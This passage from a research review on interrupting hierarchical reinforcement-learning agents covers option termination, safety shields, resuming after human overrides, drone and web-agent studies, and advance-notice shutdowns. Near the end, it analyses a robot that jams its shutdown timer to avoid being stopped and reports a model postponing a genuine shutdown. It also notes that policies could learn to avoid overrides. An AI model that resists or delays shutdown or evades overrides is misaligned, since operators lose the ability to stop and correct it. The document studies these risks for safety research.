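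*The Termination Critic* removes reward from the termination objective. It trains each option to end in a small, predictable set of states by minimising the entropy of its final state, a measure of how widely the possible end states are spread. An interruption's effect on reward therefore cannot enter this objective directly. However, an agent that recorded forced endings as the option's own would misjudge where the option leads.

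The objective does not limit how long an option lasts. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that it makes sense only if every option eventually ends, and that there is no known general way to ensure this. Their algorithm did not produce endless options in their experiments. An operator who can interrupt the agent only when an option ends would still want a hard time limit, since an option that never ended could never be stopped.

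### Does a learned termination rule help?

A designer might accept some delay if learned termination conditions improve an agent's performance. Liu and Jing found little sign of such a benefit when the agent learns these conditions by maximising reward. Their paper *When Do Options Help?* (2026), which is separate from their work on execution and policy losses, studies the rule that the option-critic update moves towards. Under this rule, an option continues only while the option's value is higher than the value of choosing again.

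If the agent uses the same estimates to choose options and to decide when to end them, the termination rule provably ends the current option at every step, exactly as if the termination probability β were 1 everywhere. This happens because the current option can never have a higher estimated value than the best available one.

The termination rule can do harm if the agent uses different estimates to choose options and to end them. An exploring agent may add a bonus for rarely tried options when choosing, but leave it out when deciding whether to terminate. In Liu and Jing's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. The agent begins by trying each option twice. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give 0. The agent is then running the bad option, and even when the bonus favours the good one, the termination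 rule compares 1/2 with 0 and doesn't switch, so the agent never gets another sample that could correct its estimate.

Regret is the total reward an agent is expected to lose compared with always making the best choice. In this example, the bounds on regret after T steps are

- at least (T − 2)/64 with the termination rule;
- at most 64 ln T + 2.15 if every option ends after one step.

After a million steps, the expected loss is therefore at least 15,600 with the rule and at most 890 without it. Across all problems of this type with M option-action pairs, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T with the rule, but no faster than about √(MT ln T) if options always end. Making the agent choose a new option at the start of each episode does not generally solve the problem.

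Liu and Jing also gave a guarantee for tasks with many states. If options always end after one step, choosing an option and then an action is equivalent to choosing the pair together. The regret of a known exploration algorithm then grows roughly like √(HSDT) over long runs, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and D the number of option-action pairs in each state.

This does not contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes accurate values and a fixed policy over options. The termination rule can also do better than always choosing again. If the good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the agent starts with the good one, not exploring saves reward. The rule's regret then stays at 2, while the regret of an agent that always chooses again reaches 3 by the eleventh step.

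An operator could break the deadlock in the first example by ending the bad option when the exploration bonus favoured the good one. The agent would then try the good option again.

### Two options against eight

Liu and Jing compared learned termination with options that always ended after one step in the four rooms, using 350 training runs for each setting. The table shows the percentage difference in the number of steps to the goal over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes. A negative number means that learned termination took fewer steps.

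| Random moves | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −23.8 | +0.7 | +11.1 |
| To a neighbouring cell, probability 1/3 | −11.6 | −0.9 | +29.9 |
| To a neighbouring cell, probability 1/2 | −18.8 | +4.8 | +37.0 |
| To any cell, probability 1/3 | −20.0 | +1.8 | +29.9 |
| To any cell, probability 1/2 | −14.6 | +5.0 | +20.6 |

Learned termination helped in all five settings with two options and hurt in all five settings with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that an agent with more options has more to explore, so a rule that blocks exploration hurts it more.

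These figures include the agents' exploratory moves during training. Liu and Jing also froze trained agents and calculated their exact performance in a version of the task with a penalty of 1 per step. The two kinds of agent performed about equally well. With eight options, they needed 117 and 122 steps on average, a difference within the margin of error. The reversal in the table may therefore partly reflect how the agents behaved while learning.

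With eight options, both kinds of agent needed about an eighth as many steps as with one, so the gain from extra options did not depend on following an option for several steps. Liu and Jing traced the gain to redundancy. In one setting, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 per cent of states, but all eight were stuck at once in only 4 per cent. When they made the agents explore actions within options, a single option was enough to solve the task.

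The evidence is limited because the examples behind the regret bounds are deliberately unfavourable and all the experiments used one floor plan. Tests with neural networks were inconclusive. With eight options, learned termination needed 29 per cent fewer steps in one environment and 16 per cent more in another, both within the margin of error. The analysis covers termination rules trained only on reward, and Liu and Jing left deliberation costs and predictable endings to future work.

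The results also fit poorly with those in their other paper, where the best agents usually ran each option to completion during training but learned to choose among options as if they could switch at any time.

Learned termination can look better when it is compared only with an agent that never ends its options early. In *Learning to Interrupt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) gave an agent hand-written hallway options and let it learn only which to choose and when to end them. They then blocked hallways at random for up to 20 steps. After about 200 episodes, this agent reached the goal in fewer steps than one that had to finish every option, and its options were much shorter. The experiment did not include an agent that chose again at every step, so the benefit may have come from being able to switch early rather than from learning when to switch.

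### Checking an option before it starts

When an operator has to wait for a boundary, the safety of the whole option matters at the moment the agent chooses it. The option shield of Ascari and colleagues relies on an estimate S(s, o) of the probability that option o will run safely from state s to its end. If safe(s, a) is the probability that a single action is safe, the estimate satisfies

S(s, o) = E[ safe(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′, o) ) ]

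The average is over the option's actions and their results. If the option ends in s′, only the safety of the action that led to s′ counts. Otherwise, the agent multiplies that action's safety by the safety of the rest of the option.

After each step, the agent moves its estimate of S towards the value inside the average, much as it learns option values in intra-option Q-learning. The correct values of S do not depend on how the agent chooses among options, so it can learn them in advance from data collected under any policy over options. An operator who changes only the choice of option therefore does not bias the estimates. If the operator overrides actions inside an option, the agent should leave the imposed steps out of its updates.

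Ascari and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the formula gives the correct probabilities if every option ends within some fixed number of steps, N. The same limit ensures that the next boundary is never more than N − 1 steps after a stop request.

Their driving experiments also compared the option shield with one that checked only the next action. On the smaller map, where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move, the option shield reduced violations by 98 per cent with estimates learned in advance and by 75 per cent with estimates learned during training. Compared with two methods that penalised violations, the reductions were about 99 per cent with estimates learned in advance and about 80 per cent with estimates learned during training. On the larger map, agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal, so the two shields could not be compared fairly.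 Each result is an average over ten runs in one simulator, with options that the researchers had written in advance.

A shield of this kind can favour short options even when they are no safer. Suppose that each step along a dangerous path is safe with probability 0.9. A five-step option along the path has an estimated safety of 0.59, while a one-step option has 0.9. The shield therefore steers the agent towards single steps, even if five of them would take it along the same path with the same total risk. This bias opposes the length incentive. To compare the choices fairly, a designer would need to estimate safety over the same number of steps for each, including the options likely to follow a short one.

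## What happens when control returns to the agent?

An agent with correct values can still behave badly after an operator returns control to it. The override may have moved the agent to a state its option was not designed for, or left it with an outdated step count or memory. The agent can resume its old option, restart it or choose again, and which is best depends on its state and memory.

### Correct values in the wrong situation

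Safe interruptibility does not cover the harm of leaving the agent in a bad position or ensure that the agent can identify which of its values apply.

Suppose the far door locks twelve steps after the robot starts to cross the room. The robot keeps a separate value estimate for each combination of cell and number of steps used. After four steps, an operator holds it still for three more. The robot's counter stops during the override, but the lock's timer keeps running. When control returns, the robot looks up cell 4 with four steps used and finds a value of 0.590. That value is correct for four steps, but seven have passed and the door is six moves away, so the robot will arrive one step too late and the crossing is worth nothing.

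### Resuming, restarting and choosing afresh

The comparison in this part is an unpublished derivation, based on the definition of an option by Sutton and colleagues.

| Choice at handback | What the agent keeps | When the choice is well defined |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | The option and its memory | The option could still be running in this state (β is below 1) |
| Restart | The option, with its memory cleared | This state is in the option's initiation set |
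| Choose afresh | Neither | At least one option can start in this state |

Sutton and colleagues consider it natural to assume that a Markov option can start wherever it can continue, so its policy needs to be defined only over its initiation set. One of their examples is an option for docking with a battery charger, which a robot can start only when the charger is in sight. If an operator moves the robot behind a cupboard, where it cannot see the charger, the docking policy does not specify an action. The option terminates there with probability 1, and the robot has to choose again.

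If a Markov option can continue from the state where the agent regains control, resuming it is the same as restarting it, because the option has no memory to clear. The two differ in states where the option can start but not continue. For example, if an operator carries a robot back to the hallway where its option started, resuming ends the option immediately, while restarting makes the robot cross the room again.

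Resuming a semi-Markov option also requires a suitable history. Sutton and colleagues define what it means to continue an option from any history that ends in the current state. After an override, the agent could use its full history, but that includes imposed moves the option's designer may not have planned for. It could leave out the override instead, but the history might then contain a jump between distant cells that no action could produce.

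An agent's memory of what it found before an interruption can be accurate but out of date when control returns. Suppose a robot is searching five shelves for a tool, spends four steps on each and always finishes its search before reporting. It has checked two shelves when an operator sends it away. Resuming the search takes 12 more steps and restarting takes 20. But somebody may have moved the tool to one of the checked shelves while the robot was away, and a robot that resumes would miss it. If missing the tool adds 40 steps of work, restarting takes fewer steps on average when the probability of such a move is above 1 in 5.

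If its values are accurate, a two-level agent that picks the highest-valued option when control returns does at least as well as one that resumes the interrupted option, for the same reason that self-interruption never makes an agent do worse. But overrides tend to leave agents in unusual states, where their values are less reliable because they have little experience there. Resuming also removes the gain that an agent committed to finishing its options can get from being interrupted.

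None of these choices is sure to redirect the agent, because an agent that chooses again may pick the same option. An operator who wants it to do something else would have to change its goal or make that option unavailable.

### Drones under temporary overrides

The most detailed evidence on returning control to the agent comes from simulated drones. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues trained a policy to fly one drone across a square 20 metres wide while avoiding ten other moving aircraft. The policy chose a turn rate every tenth of a second. It received delayed and noisy information about at most three nearby aircraft, and it received the direction of its destination for only 5 steps in every 45.

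The policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned memory from one step to the next. A network without this memory succeeded in only about 10 per cent of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

The researchers simulated each flight twice, with the same starting conditions and the same random disturbances to traffic, to isolate the effect of an override. The policy controlled one flight throughout. In the other, a supervisor took over at step 100 or 140 for 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then resumed with whatever memory it had. The supervisors ranged from a planner that knew every aircraft's true position to an antagonist that steered away from the destination and towards traffic. The researchers ran 500 pairs of flights for each setting. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps after it ended, to avoid attributing a supervisor's mistakes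 to the policy.

The researchers measured how much information the policy's memory held by fitting linear models to recover facts about the flight from it. After an override, the models recovered less, especially about past events. The loss was smaller for facts about the present, probably because new observations helped to restore them. Flights with a greater loss of information also failed more often. The override turned a success into a failure in 39 per cent of flights in the quarter with the smallest loss, compared with 54 per cent in the quarter with the largest. The association remained after the researchers accounted for the drone's displacement, heading and distance from traffic at handback.

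The researchers found stronger evidence of cause by swapping the drone's memory. They replayed an uninterrupted flight up to the moment of handback, then replaced its memory with the one from the interrupted flight. The drone's position and current observations stayed the same, but the collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent. The altered memory therefore increased collisions on its own, although the drone's changed flight path also contributed to failures after real overrides.

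The effect can outlast the override because memory and movement influence each other. When both networks received identical observations after control returned, the difference between their memories faded. In actual flight it faded much more slowly, because a changed memory led to different turns and therefore different observations, which changed the memory again.

### Why one long override does more harm

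Longer overrides caused more failures. With the antagonistic supervisor, only the interrupted flight failed in 25 per cent of pairs when the override lasted 10 steps, and in 30 per cent when it lasted 20. With a supervisor that held the drone's heading, the share rose from just under 20 per cent to 23 per cent.

A separate experiment divided the overridden time in different ways. Its failure rates were higher overall, so its rows are best compared with each other.

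| Override pattern | Total steps overridden | Missions lost to the override |
|---|---|---|
| Four overrides of 5 steps | 20 | About 30% |
| Two overrides of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One override of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three overrides of 10 steps | 30 | About 35% |

The length of the longest continuous override mattered more than the total override time. Conrad and colleagues suggest that short periods of normal flight let the policy partly correct its memory. An operator might therefore do less harm with several brief overrides than with one long one, if the danger allows.

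### Telling the policy about the override

Clearing the memory at handback, which corresponds to restarting, made collisions more frequent because it also removed useful information. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override did not reliably help either.

Conrad and colleagues instead told the network what had happened. At each step, it received the action it had proposed on the previous step and a signal that showed whether a supervisor had replaced that action. They tried three designs:

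- the dual-feature design processes this information separately from the observations, then stores both in one memory;
- the dual-memory design keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when it chooses an action;
- the gated design uses the interruption information to strengthen, weaken or shift features of the observations before they enter the memory.

All three designs preserved more information about the task than the standard recurrent policy, even though that policy had also trained with interruptions. The rate of collisions caused by an override fell from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06, a reduction of up to 74 per cent. The rate of lost missions fell from 0.23 to between 0.07 and 0.14, a reduction of up to 69 per cent. Performance without interruptions did not decline.

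The advantage was less consistent when traffic triggered the override. A supervisor could take over when another aircraft came within 2 metres, and it returned control once all other aircraft were more than 3 metres away, or after 60 steps. When the supervisor always intervened at 2 metres, the standard policy and the dual-memory design both lost about 47 per cent of missions, while the gated design lost 29 per cent and the dual-feature design 24 per cent. In a small test with a human operator and 40 flights per design, the new designs reduced lost missions from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent.

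The experiments simulated simplified two-dimensional flight, and the policy did not choose among options. The policy resembles a single long semi-Markov option with a learned memory, so the experiments compare forms of resuming with restarting but provide no evidence about choosing again among options. Conrad and colleagues left hierarchical agents to future work.

The results also do not show that the policy is safely interruptible. As in other policy-gradient methods, rewards during an override affected the credit given to earlier actions, so the policy could in principle learn to avoid overrides while also getting better at recovering from them.

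### Web agents whose users change their request

An interruption can also change the goal while the agent keeps control of its actions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied language models carrying out tasks on websites such as online shops and maps. For each of 165 tasks, they wrote three kinds of message: one that added a missing detail, one that corrected a mistake and one that withdrew an unnecessary condition.

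The researchers first ran a model on the original request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of that run, inserted the user's message and let the model continue. The website kept any changes the model had already made.

The table shows the results when the message added a missing detail. The last column counts tasks that the model completed without the message but failed with it. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

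| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 1 task |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4 tasks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 5 tasks |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 2 tasks |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 5 tasks |

Each message contained information that the model needed for the right answer, so the higher success rates do not mean that interruptions help in general. The last column is a better sign of disruption. Mistral Large 3 failed 5 of the 14 tasks that it had completed without the message, though some of these failures may be due to chance.

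An agent can understand a new request and still act on the old one. In one example, a model was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the model left the old starting point in the website's form and reported times for the wrong route. It succeeded in another run by changing the form and recalculating the route. Updating the model's memory alone would not have fixed the problem, because the form still held the old starting point.

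Zou and colleagues also inserted messages at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the original run. Opus did better with later messages, scoring 47 per cent at the earliest point and 57 per cent at the latest. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse when the message comes late, but the evidence is doubtful. The published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four points, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

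### How far such a task resembles an option

A web task has rough counterparts to the three parts of an option. The request and the website determine where the task can start, the model selects the actions, and the task ends when the model gives its answer or runs out of actions. Because the model chooses each action using its record of the task so far, the corresponding option would be semi-Markov.

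However, an option's policy and termination condition are fixed, while a new message can change both what the model does and when it treats the task as finished. In the options framework, the user replaces one option with another while the agent keeps its memory and position. The models did not learn from these interruptions, so the study does not test safe interruptibility.

Software agents have further choices when control returns. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper about the computer systems that run such agents, lists several responses to an interruption, including retrying a failed step, observing the environment again, repairing the work and rolling it back. Rolling back returns the agent to an earlier state, which a robot often cannot do. A software agent may also be unable to do this if it has already sent a message or made a payment.

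### Permission to resume

In the robot examples, the agent regains control as soon as the operator releases the button. Some proposals for software agents require a clearer signal. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, describes the safe response to an interruption as holding or cancelling pending operations, saving the current state of the work and waiting for explicit confirmation. An agent that resumes without permission fails the test, even if it acknowledged the request to stop.

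*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) likewise recommends procedures for safely resuming work after an interruption that proves unnecessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers let operators redirect an agent without ending its whole workflow. It also makes whoever controls the environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

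Existing rules give little guidance on how a stopped system should resume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but does not define the phrase.

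### Interruptions announced in advance

An agent that knows when an interruption is coming can prepare before it loses control, so that it is ready when control returns. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to make an agent prepare without resisting the interruption, and no later paper appears to have solved the problem.

An unpublished example shows why neither ignoring the stop nor simply learning from it is enough. A robot has three steps left before a scheduled stop and will do only one job. A delicate job takes five steps and earns a reward of 1, but stopping partway causes damage, which gives a reward of −1. A small job takes two steps and earns 0.3. The robot could also spend one step jamming the timer, which would prevent the stop but reduce its reward by 0.1.

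| How the robot treats the stop | Delicate job | Small job | Jam the timer first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Delicate job |
| Learns that it can prevent it | −1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Jam the timer |
| Assumes that it will come regardless | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Small job |

Only a robot that treats the time of the stop as fixed prepares without resisting. A possible learning rule adds a countdown n, the number of steps until the stop, to each estimate:

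Q(s, n, a) ← Q(s, n, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, n − 1, a′) − Q(s, n, a) ]

The countdown falls by one after every step, even if the robot has jammed the timer. When it reaches 0, the update uses the value of being stopped in the robot's current state, whether or not the stop happens. Jamming the timer therefore never appears to gain the robot any time.

Pardo and colleagues gave their agents a clock that shows when to finish, whereas the rule above also removes the benefit of changing the deadline. However, the rule requires the designer to know the loss from a stop in each state, including states where no stop has occurred. It also gives the robot no reason to protect the timer, and the robot might try to influence the schedule before anyone announces it.

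With options, the robot must also consider whether an option will finish in time. Suppose a hallway option takes three steps half the time and five steps the other half. The reward is 1 for finishing and −1 for stopping partway. Four steps of notice matches the average duration, but the option then finishes only half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. With five steps of notice, it always finishes and its value is 1.

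If every option lasts at most N steps, an operator who gives N − 1 steps of notice can always stop the agent at an option boundary. The guarantee also holds there for agents that learn about whole options.

It can be hard to tell preparation from resistance. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 postponed a genuine shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Submitting the work would have been sensible preparation if the model had received notice, but the request was to stop immediately. The researchers called this scenario a scheduled shutdown, but none of the models had advance warning, so the results do not show whether they would use notice to prepare for the stop or to avoid it.
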